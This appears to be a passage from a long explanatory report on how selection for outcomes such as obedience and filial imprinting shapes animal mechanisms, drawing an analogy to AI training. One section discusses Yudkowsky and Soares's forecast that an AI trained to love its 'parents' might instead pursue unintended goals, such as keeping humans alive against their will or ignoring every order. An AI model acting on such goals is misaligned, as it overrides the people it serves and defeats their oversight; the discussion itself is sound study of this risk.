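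Brains also learned from rewards long before they could reason about distant consequences. An animal that eats fatty food in autumn can't foresee that the fat will get it through the winter to mate in spring. But it can taste the food immediately, and animals that enjoyed the taste left more young. When our ancestors later became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already enjoyed. Yudkowsky says the original criterion, reproductive success, "splintered into a thousand shards of desire". To replace these rewards with a single goal, evolution would have had to rebuild working machinery, which it changes only in small steps.

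This example refutes the general inference, but it tells us less about obedience. An autumn meal may not affect reproduction until months later, while an order is carried out within seconds. Inherited rewards can track obedience much more closely than they can track number of descendants, so we should expect less splintering. There would probably still be some. A pup that learns to obey because its mother then makes soothing noises may come to want the noises themselves and find other ways to get them.

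### Obeying always and obeying with exceptions

A child's obedience depends partly on its upbringing, but Yudkowsky argues in the essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*, on Read the Sequences, that upbringing has this effect only because the child inherits machinery that responds to it. A fish, in his example, can't be raised as a Mormon. The title refers to a television story in which a captain captures an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. He pries off the lever that controls this power and carries it back to his own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thinks people make the captain's mistake about upbringing because they can see it vary between families, while the inherited machinery is always there and out of sight.

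The essay relies on what Yudkowsky calls a truism of evolutionary biology, that conditional responses require more genetic complexity than unconditional ones. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs the machinery for growing the coat, a way to sense cold and a connection between the two, while an animal that always grows a thick coat needs only the machinery for growing it.

By this standard, obedience is already a complex trait. The counterpart of the animal with the permanent coat is a pup that never leaves the burrow. A pup that comes in when its mother calls also has to recognise the call and connect it to coming in.

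One reader objected that the truism fails when general intelligence is involved. A creature that can multiply 7 by 8 and 432 by 8,902, but not 6 by 13, probably takes more machinery than a creature that can do all three. Another reader replied that this is true of algorithms in general, because a program that multiplies any two numbers is shorter than one that does so with certain exceptions. This assumes the creature calculates its answers. If it looked them up in a table, leaving one out would save space.

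Multiplication is a conditional response, since the answer depends on the numbers. The example shows that a creature can respond correctly to more situations with less machinery if one procedure covers them all, not that conditions add no complexity. A pup that understands orders in general might therefore be simpler than one with separate circuits for a thousand particular orders, although it would be more complex than a pup that can only come in when called.

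For a pup that already has the general ability, both arguments imply that "obey unless the order is to eat red berries" takes more machinery than "always obey". The pup also needs a way to detect that order and block its usual response. The matching circuit's check on the caller's smell is an exception of this kind.

But some exceptions are just gaps in what the agent's machinery can do. A pup that comes when called unless it is asleep, terrified or out of earshot has no detector for these conditions; its machinery for obeying doesn't work in them. To make the pup always obey, selection would have to add something, such as hearing that stays alert during sleep or a way for the call to overcome terror. The pup that always obeys is therefore more complicated, even though "always obey" is a shorter description. If disobedience in some rare situation never affected survival, selection would not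 have closed that gap, so we should expect obedience to have exceptions that nobody would think to put in the specification.

### How much information selection supplies

If selection for obedience is to shape a mechanism in detail, it has to supply the information that distinguishes that mechanism from the alternatives. In the simplest model, individuals reproduce asexually, their offspring are exact copies of them, and a breeder keeps a fraction *s* of each generation. Even if she keeps every individual with a certain variant, the variant's share of the survivors can be at most 1/*s* times its earlier share. One bit corresponds to halving the possibilities, so she supplies at most

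−log<sub>2</sub> *s* bits per generation.

If the selector keeps a quarter of each generation, the limit is 2 bits per generation. A variant that only one individual in 1,024 has is 10 bits away from being universal, so it will take at least five generations to get there.

The actual gain is often far below the limit. In the invented population from the start of this report, 55 per cent of the young survived, which would allow a gain of up to 0.86 bits. But the obedient share rose only from 50 to 54.5 per cent, a gain of about 0.13 bits, because most of the deaths had nothing to do with obedience. By the time all the young are obedient, the total gain will be one bit, which is enough to determine which of two existing variants prevails but not enough to specify the structure of an ear.

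According to the physicist David MacKay, the geneticist Motoo Kimura argued in 1961 that selection can add at most one bit of information per generation, if a generation is the time a population takes to double. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) defends a similar limit, which Worden derived in 1995 and says also holds for sexual species. If each pair has *N* offspring on average, the long-term gain is less than about log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/2) bits per generation. With 16 offspring per pair, the limit is about 3 bits, shared among all the species' traits.

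MacKay reached a very different result for sexual species in 1999. In his model, a genome has *G* sites, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. With recombination, which mixes the genes of two parents, it can gain on the order of √*G* bits. If a genome has 10,000 random sites, most individuals have between 4,900 and 5,100 good ones. Removing the worse half of the population raises the average by about 40. Recombination then restores much of the variation by producing new combinations, so the next round of selection can raise the average by a similar amount. For a genome of 10<sup>8</sup> bits, the rate could be around 10,000 bits per generation.

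Worden objects that fitness doesn't add up in this way. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme in it works, and an eye or a brain depends on many parts that fit together. He also objects to counting good sites in the genome, because his own limit is on information that shows up in bodies and behaviour.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that doesn't depend on additive fitness. They compare the populations that evolution tends to produce under selection with those it would produce through mutation and chance alone, and measure the difference in bits. In a population of *N* individuals, this difference grows in one generation by at most

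*k* × *N* × *C*.

Here *C* measures how unequally individuals reproduce, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection affects both parents. If a breeder keeps a fraction *s* of the individuals and those all breed equally, *C* is −log<sub>2</sub> *s*. The limit can therefore be thousands of times higher than Kimura's or Worden's in a large population.

The population can approach the higher limit only when selection on each gene is weak. A new variant that doesn't affect fitness usually disappears by chance, and a slight advantage can improve its odds while making reproduction only slightly more unequal. Strong selection is less efficient because much of it affects how fast a variant spreads rather than whether it eventually spreads. In the extreme case, only carriers of the variant breed, so it takes over in one generation and the gain is only *C*. Hledík and colleagues say this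 is why earlier calculations that left out chance gave stricter limits. By their formula, a population of 10,000 could gain about 600 bits per generation with quite weak selection, though they think our ancestors are unlikely to have kept up that rate for a million generations.

The limit of a few bits is not a general law. Worden is right that additive fitness is a poor model of an eye, but traits that depend on many genes of small effect are common, and selection can act on many such genes at once. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky used the one-bit limit and the rate of copying errors to calculate how much of the human genome could be meaningful. He then wrote a simulation that didn't give the expected results, and advised readers not to cite his calculation.

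### Where the rest of the agent comes from

Even on a generous estimate, selection for obedience supplies only part of an obedient animal's design, and most of the rest is older. Worden argues that the design information added to the human brain in the past two million years must be very small compared with what was already in the mammalian brain. If a generation lasts 20 years, that period spans 100,000 generations, which under his limit could have added fewer than 100,000 bits to the brain's design.

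He also describes how a species could appear to exceed the limit. Suppose a single gene has switched off eye growth in moles, but they still carry all the genes for making eyes. If their descendants came to live above ground, they could regain complete eyes within a few generations. Selection would have done little more than switch eye growth back on. A breeder may get obedience in a similar way if her animals already have most of the machinery for attending to a parent.

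Chance also lengthens the description of an animal without making the animal more obedient. Hledík and colleagues note that where selection doesn't favour any particular letter of DNA, the letter will be more or less random, and a second population that evolved under identical conditions would probably have a different one.

Even the selected part can be largely accidental in its details. In one simulation, 1,000 sites contributed equally to a single trait, and selection favoured higher values. This shifted the trait far from where chance would have left it, by 88 bits in total. But each site accounted for only 0.088 bits, so it had the favoured variant about two-thirds of the time instead of half. Two individuals from separate populations of this kind would have similar trait values but differ at about 440 of the 1,000 sites. If the trait were readiness to obey, they would be about equally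 obedient for largely different genetic reasons.

### Whether simple mechanisms arise more often

The best reply to the premise-by-premise argument is that many mechanisms pass the test but are not equally likely to arise. Suppose that 1,000 complicated circuits and one simple circuit all make pups obey. The simple one will arise first in about one case in 1,000 if mutations produce every circuit equally often, but in 99.9 per cent of cases if they produce it a million times as often as any particular complicated one.

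In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022), Johnston, Dingle and colleagues explain why mutations might favour simple forms. A monkey typing at random on a keyboard with *M* keys has a 1/*M*<sup>1000</sup> chance of typing "01" 500 times in a row. But if a computer runs what the monkey types as a program, a 21-character instruction to print "01" 500 times is enough, and the chance of typing that is 1/*M*<sup>21</sup>. A genome is like the program, and development is like the computer that runs it. A form made of repeated parts needs fewer instructions, which leaves more of the genome free to vary without changing the form, so more genomes produce it.

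For maps from genomes to forms that meet certain conditions, the probability that a random genome produces a form *p* has an upper limit:

P(*p*) ≤ 2<sup>−*a*K̃(*p*) − *b*</sup>

K̃(*p*) is an estimate of the form's description length, and *a* and *b* are constants for the map. If *a* is 0.75, adding four units of complexity divides the limit by eight.

Johnston and colleagues tested this idea on simulated shapes that assemble themselves from square tiles. The genome specifies the tiles and which of their edges stick together. They gave every shape made of 16 tiles the same fitness, so selection did not favour symmetry. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, and the 17 most symmetrical ones made up about 30 per cent of the outcomes, about 230,000 times their share of the possible shapes.

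They found similar patterns in real molecules. Among 34,287 protein complexes, simple and symmetrical arrangements were far more common than they are among all possible arrangements. RNA strands 30 letters long can fold into about three million structures, but a database of natural RNA contained only 17,603 of them, mostly simple ones. The frequencies of these structures in the database matched fairly well how often random sequences produced them. When they varied the 156 parameters in a model of the yeast cell cycle, simple patterns of activity were the most common, and the natural pattern was among the simplest and most likely. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same bias in biomorphs, computer-drawn figures that Dawkins designed as a simplified model of how bodies develop, but warns that clear evidence will be harder to find in real development.

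There is a parallel argument about artificial neural networks. According to Johnston and colleagues, networks with randomly chosen parameters tend strongly towards simple outputs, and ordinary training finds these outputs about as often as random sampling does. One participant in an online debate about AI risk used this bias to criticise the claim that nobody can tell what training will produce because so many networks would pass the test. Many parameter settings might pass, but most could compute much the same simple function. Another participant replied that we can't tell from a bias towards simple functions whether the simplest one is the one the engineers wanted.

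The evidence from evolution also has limits. Johnston and colleagues say that the bias may be weak for complex traits that depend on many genes, and readiness to obey may well be one of them. They also leave open how the bias changes in systems with more logical depth, where even a short program has to run for a long time. In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022), they agree with their critics that the asymmetry of brains may be useful, and note that complex and asymmetrical structures are common at every scale in biology. They predict that earlier forms should be simpler than later ones and that random mutations should tend to simplify, but they leave open whether this can be observed in the evolution of brains.

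More importantly, the simplest mechanism that passes the test may not be obedience. "Approach the familiar voice" probably takes fewer changes to a pup's brain than "work out what your mother wants and do it". If so, a bias towards simplicity would make the first rule more likely, and a pup with that rule would follow an impostor whose voice was familiar. The first biologist would therefore be right to expect a simple principle, but could easily expect the wrong one. Similarly, image classifiers often rely on features that predict the right label but that people don't notice.

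### An AI that loves its "parents"

Some people hope that AI will treat humanity well because it will see us as its parents. In *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, published in 2025 on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that an AI encouraged to love its parents would "at best" end up with "complicated correlates of filial responsibility". It might understand exactly what people mean by "filial responsibility" and still care about something else. Their prediction depends on the arguments above.

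Their first reason is that children's care for their parents is rare among animals, and humans evolved it under particular conditions, including a long childhood, life in groups and elders who could help with grandchildren. They think none of these conditions is likely to hold for AI. Their second reason, from *Thou Art Godshatter*, is that natural selection favoured reproductive success, but people mostly care about things that used to go along with it.

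The evolutionary history is a good reason not to expect such care to appear by itself. *Detached Lever Fallacy* supports this too, since a kind upbringing can have its usual effect only on a creature with the machinery to respond to it. But we can't infer from either point what happens when engineers deliberately train for the response. In the essay's scenario, programmers would have to write the response line by line. Engineers who train a system on human writing don't have to, although they may not know which responses the training has produced.

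Natural selection is also an imperfect analogy for AI training. No ancestral brain contained the concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not attach a motive to it. But a system trained on human writing may acquire a usable concept of parents before anyone encourages it to care about them. Training can also supply much more information than keeping or discarding whole individuals, because engineers can show the system billions of examples and adjust it in response to its errors. These differences make it easier for engineers to aim at what they want, but the examples still won't cover every situation.

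The forecast makes two claims, that the AI would care about something other than what its trainers meant and that what it cared about would be complicated. The first claim has better support, because a rule of thumb can agree with the intended goal in every training example and depart from it later, as the pup's does when an impostor calls. The second requires a reason to expect complicated motives rather than simple ones, and a bias towards simplicity would make them less likely. Evolution did produce complicated motives in humans, but Yudkowsky attributes this largely to early brains being able to respond only to short-term rewards, a limit that may not apply to a system that already understands what its trainers want.

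Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the actual outcome seems impossible to predict, so it could be simple. Some of their own examples are, such as an AI that keeps humans alive against their will, or one that prevents them from having children while giving the last generation a modestly comfortable life. "Keep your parents alive" is about as short as "Do what your parents say", and an AI that followed the first could ignore every order its parents gave.

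## How animals come to follow, heed and care for their parents

Newly hatched chicks follow their mother, and within a few days they can tell her from other hens. Biologists call the process by which a young animal comes to follow one particular companion *filial imprinting*. It makes a good comparison with the imaginary pups because experimenters have separated the parts of its mechanism. The outcome is that the chick follows its mother. The mechanism combines an inborn attraction to certain shapes and movements with rapid learning of whatever the chick then sees.

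### What a chick learns

In a typical experiment, chicks hatch in darkness and then spend time with one conspicuous object, such as a rotating red box lit from inside. Later, each chick chooses between that object and another, such as a rotating blue cylinder. The usual measure, which McCabe (2026) describes in *Filial Imprinting*, is a *preference score*, the percentage of the chick's approach activity that goes towards the familiar object. A score of 50 means no preference, and 100 means the chick approached only the familiar object.

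A chick that spends fifteen minutes with the box or the cylinder can form a preference for it that lasts at least two days. An hour gives about the same preference score, but makes the preference harder to change if the chick sees the other object the next day. Chicks take longer to learn to tell two hens apart, but can do it after four 50-minute sessions with the stuffed skin of one particular jungle fowl, the wild form of the domestic chicken.

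Sleep matters too. In one experiment, chicks that rested soon after training averaged a score of 84.8, while chicks that researchers kept disturbing during those hours and let rest only later averaged 56.2.

The memory depends on a part of the forebrain called the intermediate and medial mesopallium, or IMM. According to *Molecular mechanisms of memory in imprinting* (2015), it makes up about 3 per cent of the telencephalon, the front division of the brain. Chicks that lose the IMM on both sides before training do not imprint on an artificial object. When researchers stimulated the IMM with electrical pulses at one of two rates for a total of five hours, the chicks later preferred to approach a light that flashed at the same rate. Stimulating two visual areas had no such effect.

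### What attracts a chick before it has learned anything

In 1984 McCabe and the neuroscientist Gabriel Horn reviewed several experiments in which researchers had destroyed the IMM. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) reports that the damage largely eliminated chicks' learned preferences for coloured boxes and cylinders, but only partly eliminated the preference in chicks trained with a stuffed jungle fowl. Something outside the IMM was apparently drawing them to the fowl.

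Horn, Mark Johnson and Johan Bolhuis tested this with chicks that had never seen a hen (Bolhuis, 1991, *Mechanisms of avian imprinting*). About 24 hours after hatching, the chicks spent two one-hour periods in running wheels, still in darkness. Two hours later, some of them chose between a rotating stuffed fowl and a rotating red box. Others made the same choice 24 hours after the running wheels. The chicks tested after two hours had no significant preference. Those tested later, by then about 50 hours old, preferred the fowl, although they had only been handled and exercised in the dark. Chicks left undisturbed in the incubator did not develop the preference.

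The attraction also appeared in chicks that had already been trained, some with the fowl, some with the red box and some with only white light. In all three groups, the preference for the fowl was stronger a day after training than two hours after it, while the difference training had made between the groups stayed about the same. Learning and the inborn attraction therefore both contributed to a chick's choice.

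Johnson and Horn cut up stuffed fowl to find out what the chicks were responding to. The chicks found a complete bird no more attractive than a head and neck alone, or than a bird with its wings, head and legs in the wrong places. They preferred the complete bird only when the alternative had no recognisable parts, such as a box with small pieces of pelt glued to it. Later work narrowed the cue to the arrangement of the eyes and mouth. But the chicks did not prefer a stuffed hen to a stuffed duck, or even to a stuffed polecat, though polecats eat chicks.

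Johnson, Senju and Tomalski (2014) describe the resulting theory in *The two-process theory of face processing*. One brain system makes the chick turn towards objects with roughly the right head and neck, and another, which depends on the IMM, learns the features of whatever the chick attends to. A chick whose IMM has been destroyed still develops the attraction but can't learn to tell one stuffed hen from another, so it may approach hens but can't recognise its mother.

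Valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy, has the opposite effect to the brain damage. The review *Face processing in animal models* (2024) reports that chicks exposed to the drug are worse at orienting to a stuffed hen, to movements typical of animals and to face-like patterns. *Embryonic Exposure to Valproic Acid Impairs Social Predispositions of Newly-Hatched Chicks* (2018) reports that such chicks could still imprint on artificial objects, and that their preference did not differ significantly from that of untreated chicks. These findings make it less likely that the earlier results arose simply because a stuffed hen is a stronger stimulus and damaged brains can still cope with strong stimuli.

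| Treatment | Learned preference for an artificial object | Inborn attraction to a hen |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying the IMM | Severely impaired | Still develops |
| Valproic acid before hatching | No detectable change | Impaired |

The untreated chicks in the drug experiment imprinted fairly weakly, with an average score equivalent to 63.5, so the test might have missed a modest effect on learning. But a single system that varied only in strength would not easily explain both rows of the table.

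Giorgio Vallortigara's group at the University of Trento and others have since found more inborn preferences. Chicks favour objects that start moving by themselves, change speed or move along their longer axis. In *A spontaneous gravity prior* (2023), they preferred objects that moved upwards, against gravity. *When shapes are more than shapes* (2023) reports that two-day-old chicks that had never seen any face preferred human faces to scrambled versions. But in *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation* (2023), Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues found no preference for another plausible sign of an animal.

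These preferences also seem to depend on different brain regions from the learned memory. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* (2024) links the lateral septum, part of a network involved in social behaviour, with the response to movement. *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala* (2019) reports that another region of that network responds to a naturalistic social stimulus.

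Selection can change at least some of the inborn part. Bolhuis mentions experiments that shifted the colour preferences of quail by selecting, over several generations, for the colours that untrained chicks approached. A colour preference is a much simpler trait than an attraction to faces, but the experiments show that differences in chicks' starting biases can be inherited.

A computer model suggests that combining an inborn attraction with learning may take little machinery. *A Neural Network Model of Naive Preference and Filial Imprinting*, by Hadden, describes a network that received pictures on a grid of six by six pixels. Fixed connections made it "approach" a head and neck, while a separate layer of three units learned from experience. In ten versions of the network, training and the inborn attraction changed its preferences in the same directions as they do in chicks. But Hadden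 used only three pictures, and the attraction appeared quickly in the network and then faded, whereas in chicks it grows over several hours.

### When the wrong thing moves first

If there is no hen, a chick will follow almost any conspicuous moving object bigger than a matchbox. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz found that newly hatched greylag geese would follow their human keeper. Such a gosling's eyes and memory work normally, and the mechanism that makes it follow is doing what it did in its ancestors, but the first large moving thing it sees is a person.

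Imprinting on the wrong object can also keep a chick from correcting the mistake, because an imprinted chick stays near the familiar object and avoids new ones. A chick that has spent its first days with a red box may run away from a hen. In the wild this rarely matters, because a hen is nearly always close by when her eggs hatch. Johnson and colleagues point out that the inborn attraction only has to distinguish her from the other things a chick is likely to meet in its first few days.

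Imprinting is less final than Lorenz believed. Chicks exposed first to a green or blue ball, then for a long time to a ball of the other colour, came to prefer the later ball. In another experiment, however, chicks that spent three days alone after exposure to the second object tended to return to the first. A lost chick could thus attach itself to a new protector and still have some tendency to go back to its mother if she reappeared.

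McCabe suggests why an attraction that includes polecats could have been useful. Handling brings the attraction out in the laboratory, and in nature the mild stress of being alone might do the same. If an isolated chick has many more fowl than predators around it, approaching anything with a face will usually lead it to a protective adult. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments with stuffed animals don't test it. A test would require comparing the survival of chicks with broader and narrower attractions.

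Different species of bird can stay with their parents through different mechanisms. Lorenz could not get newly hatched curlews to follow a person as goslings did. He concluded that the curlew hatches with a fairly complete pattern for recognizing the right companion, while the goose acquires most of its pattern by experience. If he was right, someone who saw only that the young of both species follow their parents in the wild could not tell that a person could replace the parent for goslings but not for curlews.

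### Whether it pays to obey

A chick that follows its mother is mostly doing what it already wants to do, but obedience can also require giving up food, waiting for a turn or helping a sibling. In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that natural selection should often make parents and their young disagree about such things.

Suppose a young animal can take extra food that adds *B* to its own expected reproductive success and subtracts *C* from a full sibling's. A parent is equally related to both young, since each inherits half the parent's genes, so the parent does best if the animal stops once *C* exceeds *B*. But the young animal shares, on average, only half its genes with the sibling, so a loss to the sibling counts half as much as an equal loss to itself. It does best to stop only when *C* exceeds 2*B*.

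If *B* is 3 and *C* is 5, the two sums are:

Parent: ½ × 3 − ½ × 5 = −1

Offspring: 3 − ½ × 5 = +0.5

Selection therefore favours a parent that tries to make its youngster leave food for a sister, and a youngster that takes the food anyway. If *C* were 2, both would do better if the youngster ate, and if *C* were 7, both would do better if it stopped. With half-siblings, which share only a quarter of their genes, the youngster would not stop until *C* exceeded 4*B*.

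Alexander, the biologist who thought selection acts most directly on behaviour, argued in 1974 that parents must win this conflict with their young. A youngster with a gene that makes it take too much from its parents will pass the gene to some of its own young. They will take too much from it in turn, so it will rear fewer offspring in total. Alexander inferred that such a gene could not spread.

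Dawkins replied in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that the argument works just as well in reverse. A gene that makes a parent enforce fair shares might help the parent, but it would have put that parent at a disadvantage when it was young. The genetics don't favour the parent, because parent and offspring are equally related to each other. The numbers above show where Alexander's inference fails. Suppose the gene for taking the food is rare and one parent carries it, so each of its young has a half chance of inheriting it. When a young carrier takes the food, it gains 3. Its sibling loses 5, but has only a half chance of being a carrier, so the average loss to carriers is 2.5. The brood loses 2 overall, but the carriers in it gain 0.5 on average, so the gene can spread even though parents with it rear fewer young. Alexander later conceded that parental victory doesn't follow from the genetics.

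Parents may still win because they are bigger, know more and control the food. But a chick knows how hungry it is, while its parent has to judge by its begging. If parents give more to young that beg harder, the young have a reason to exaggerate. Dawkins expected some sort of compromise that would depend on these practical advantages.

This makes selection for unconditional obedience unlikely, but selection could still favour a broad tendency to obey. Suppose a pup gains 3 by obeying an order to hide from a hawk and loses 0.5, by the calculation above, each time it obeys an order to leave food for a sibling. If it can't tell the two kinds of order apart, it does better to obey all of them than none, as long as it hears fewer than six food orders for each hawk order. But it would do best to obey only the hawk orders, so selection would favour pups that attend to the difference, and might favour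 parents that make one kind of order sound like the other.

Trivers similarly thought that offspring could not rely on their parents for disinterested guidance. He expected them to be open to some kinds of teaching and resistant to others.

### Believing what parents say

Dawkins proposed that children's brains come with a rule to believe and obey their elders, which fits heeding parents better than following or caring for them. A parent's warning about crocodiles is worth heeding because the parent gains nothing if the child is eaten. But he added that a child who follows the rule cannot tell good advice from bad. It will trust an instruction to sacrifice a goat for rain as much as the warning about crocodiles, and later pass both on to its own children, so the same rule explains both useful and useless beliefs.

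However, children can sort advice to some extent, by considering a speaker's past accuracy and by comparing what they hear with what they see. In a study published in 2009, Kathleen Corriveau, Paul Harris and colleagues followed 147 children from about age four to about age five. Each child heard their mother and a stranger make conflicting claims. The children generally believed their mothers when what they could see fitted both claims equally well, but generally believed the stranger when it favoured the stranger's claim.

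The children's responses varied with their attachment to their mothers, which the researchers had assessed in infancy. Securely attached children were especially likely to switch between the two adults according to the evidence. Children with one kind of insecure attachment relied on their mothers less, regardless of what they could see, and children with another kind relied on them more.

These results suggest that young children give extra weight to what a parent says but don't always believe it. They fit a revised version of Dawkins's rule, such as "believe your parents unless you can see that they are wrong". A child can't check a warning about crocodiles without risking its life, so the revised rule would keep most of the benefit Dawkins had in mind. It would also leave the child open to believing claims that nobody can easily check, including the one about the goat.

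### Grown offspring that look after their parents

Caring for an old parent requires more than a tendency to follow or obey it. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that such care is rare among animals and not universal even among primates. They connect it in humans with *cooperative breeding*, in which grown offspring stay with the family and help to rear younger relatives. They cite no zoological studies for either claim, so the proposed link needs support from other sources.

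Kinship gives a reason to expect grown young to help their parents. An animal is as closely related to a full sibling as to its own young, so if it has little chance of finding a territory and a mate, it may do better to stay at home and help its parents raise more siblings. Grown Florida scrub jays, for example, often stay with their parents, bring food to the next brood and help drive off predators. This saves the parents work, but the helpers are tending the nest and need not have any special tendency to look after the parents themselves.

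Honeybee workers have evolved to care for their mother without having to know who she is. They feed and groom the queen, who is usually their mother and whose eggs become their siblings, but they recognise her largely by chemical signals. If a beekeeper replaces her with an unrelated queen and protects the newcomer in a cage for a few days, the workers will usually accept and feed her.

Once a parent can no longer breed, keeping it alive produces no more siblings. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that natural selection could still have favored care for old parents among our ancestors if such care helped siblings indirectly, or if grandparents helped to raise grandchildren. For example, selection would favor a woman giving food to her mother if the grandmother's help added more to the survival of the woman's children than the food would have. Yudkowsky and Soares also think societies that encouraged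 such care had an advantage.

The explanation may be right, but cooperative breeding also keeps relatives together for years, which gives them more chances to help one another in all kinds of ways. Grown humans can also care for their parents out of gratitude, habit or a sense of duty learned from others. So even if care for parents helped our ancestors' families, it may have come from general abilities to form attachments and follow customs, without an inherited mechanism specifically for looking after the old.

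### Whether genes can refer to a parent

Genes can't describe a particular mother, because every generation has new ones. Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes can't directly refer to the general idea of a family member either. His reasoning is as follows:

1. People learn concepts such as "family" and "death", and probably store them in the cortex, whose connections he thinks are close to random at the start.
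2. The place and form in which a brain stores such a concept are therefore hard to predict. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person.
3. A circuit that detected thoughts of death or family would have to connect to the right cells, and genes can't specify in advance which cells those will be.

Turner accepts that genes help to build the whole adult brain, including its concepts. He also thinks genes could specify a detector for cute faces, because the cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places. The chick's attraction to a head and neck seems to come from a detector of this kind. Turner's claim is about circuits that respond to a learned idea, whatever the person is looking at.

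Turner argues that people's care for others can't come from a circuit that looks for the concept of a person in a fixed place in the brain. Such a circuit could work if every brain learned to detect edges, then shapes, then people, and stored each near the last. But people who are blind from birth have very differently organised brains, so the circuit would look in the wrong place. They still care about others.

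Imprinting suggests another use for a predictable location. The IMM is in the same part of the brain in every chick, whatever the chick has learned, and some of its connections lead to regions that probably control movement. Genes could connect the IMM's output to approaching without specifying which cells will come to represent the mother. The chick would then approach whatever the IMM recognised. Turner's example of blindness doesn't count against this arrangement, because the genes don't have to locate a particular concept. But the arrangement can't distinguish a mother from a red box, so the chick would approach whichever companion was familiar, which is usually its mother.

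A critic proposed that genes could point to a concept by examples. As a deliberately crude illustration, the genome might encode a few pictures of trees and, once the brain had developed, connect something to whichever cell responded to them most strongly. Death could have several such pointers, since it follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to do anything. Without defining death exactly, the pointers could still distinguish it from the brain's other concepts.

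Turner granted that a complicated genome might do this, but thought it unlikely to work in practice. Pope, who had argued that upbringing and reward circuitry screen off evolution, pointed out that children often have to learn that death is bad and is not just a long sleep. If the aversion were built in, he would expect it to appear as soon as a child acquired the concept of death. He added that anyone who wants to go on doing things has a reason to avoid death, even without a special circuit for fearing it. The critic conceded that the fear of death might come from other fears, but thought some of those were abstract too.

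Another reader suggested a version much closer to imprinting, in which genes could build a face detector, store the face a baby sees most often and link it to reward. Turner didn't object, but said this would probably not locate the concept of "family" that the child later learned. Evidence from chicks supports both views. A chick has an inborn pattern that works like a rough example, but it acts before the chick has learned what its mother looks like. The pattern affects what the chick looks at, and so what it learns, rather than picking out the right memory in a finished brain.

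Human babies may start in a similar way. Morton and Johnson, who extended the theory of imprinting to infants in 1991, describe an experiment with 41 newborns between 15 and 69 minutes old. The babies followed a simple drawing of a face with their eyes farther than they followed a scrambled face or an upside-down pattern, but not significantly farther than three dark squares in the positions of the eyes and mouth. Morton and Johnson think this crude preference might have no direct connection in the brain to the system that learns faces. It could simply make babies look at faces, which are common around them, and an ordinary learning system would then learn those faces.

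The evidence from chicks fits this possibility. Bolhuis and his colleagues let chicks develop the inborn attraction, then trained them with a red box, and the chicks still learned to prefer the box to other objects. If the attraction were a filter that let only hen-like objects into memory, these chicks should not have been able to imprint on the box.

Other critics thought Turner was asking the wrong question. One argued that genes don't need access to anything in the finished brain. Different gene variants produce slightly different brains, and the variants whose bearers avoid death become more common. Jumping spiders, for example, have extra eyes that detect predators approaching from behind. A biologist can call these eyes an adaptation against dying, although they contain no idea of death. Turner agreed that evolution shapes animals in this way. As in his exchange with Arnold, he objected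 only to inferring a particular mechanism from it, such as a circuit that responds to the thought of death.

He also warned that successful adaptations are easier to notice than missing ones. In his hypothetical example, adult frogs learn that a certain undercurrent is deadly, but the undercurrent leaves no sign that an inherited detector could use. Selection might then fail to make frogs afraid of it, and a biologist admiring their many other defences might never notice that this one was missing. In a similar real case, a young chick's attraction to faces extends to the polecat, one of its predators, even though running away would obviously be better.

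The most direct challenge came from a commenter who made an argument similar to Byrnes's account of how a child comes to fear touching the stove. If newer parts of the brain learn to predict the responses of older ones, a learned idea becomes connected to fear as it forms, so nothing has to locate it afterwards. As evidence, the commenter said that just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off an old bodily fear response. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but doubted that anyone knew it gave genes meaningful access to abstract concepts.

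Imprinting shows that the general strategy can work for an individual. With a crude attraction, a memory and a hen in the right place, a chick forms a strong, lasting attachment to a hen that its genes could not have specified. Imprinting doesn't show that the strategy can give an animal the abstract idea of a parent. McCabe reports that ducklings imprinted on a pair of matching objects later preferred new pairs that matched, so ducklings can learn something fairly abstract. But nobody has shown that a duckling distinguishes the animal that hatched it from the animal it grew up following. Humans can make that distinction, and people who learn as adults that they were adopted usually go on loving the people who raised them.

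## What breeders and engineers get when they select on an outcome

### Writing a mechanism and scoring results

Suppose two engineers each want a robot dog that comes when its owner calls. The first writes a program that compares each sound with a recording of the owner's voice, works out where the sound came from and moves the legs in that direction. If the dog goes to the wrong person, she can look for the line of code that caused the mistake. The second engineer loads random programs into a thousand dogs, calls them, keeps the programs of the ten that come closest, makes copies of those programs with random changes and calls again. After enough rounds she has a dog that comes when called, but she may have no idea how it does so.

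The first engineer writes the mechanism and so has to understand at least one way of doing the task, while the second only scores results and has to recognise success. Animal breeders also select by scoring results. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* quotes Darwin's remark in *On the Origin of Species* that man "can act only on external and visible characters". A modern breeder can add hormone measurements or hip X-rays to her test, but she still has to wait for an animal that passes it.

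Many engineers design part of a mechanism and select the rest by its outcome. Someone who trains a neural network writes the code that lays out the network and scores its answers, but training produces the millions of parameter values.

### The breeder's equation

Breeders can predict how much a trait will change without knowing how it works. They use a short formula:

R = h²S

*S*, the selection differential, is the difference between the average of the animals chosen as parents and the average of the whole generation. *R*, the response, is how much the next generation's average rises. *h²*, the heritability, is the proportion of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences whose effects add up, so parents pass them on reliably.

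Suppose young dogs in a kennel come to 50 calls out of 100 on average, and the breeder mates dogs that average 60. The selection differential, *S*, is then 10. If the heritability is 0.2, the response to selection, *R*, is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the next generation should average 52. If the dogs differed only because some had just eaten, the heritability would be zero and the next generation would average 50 again.

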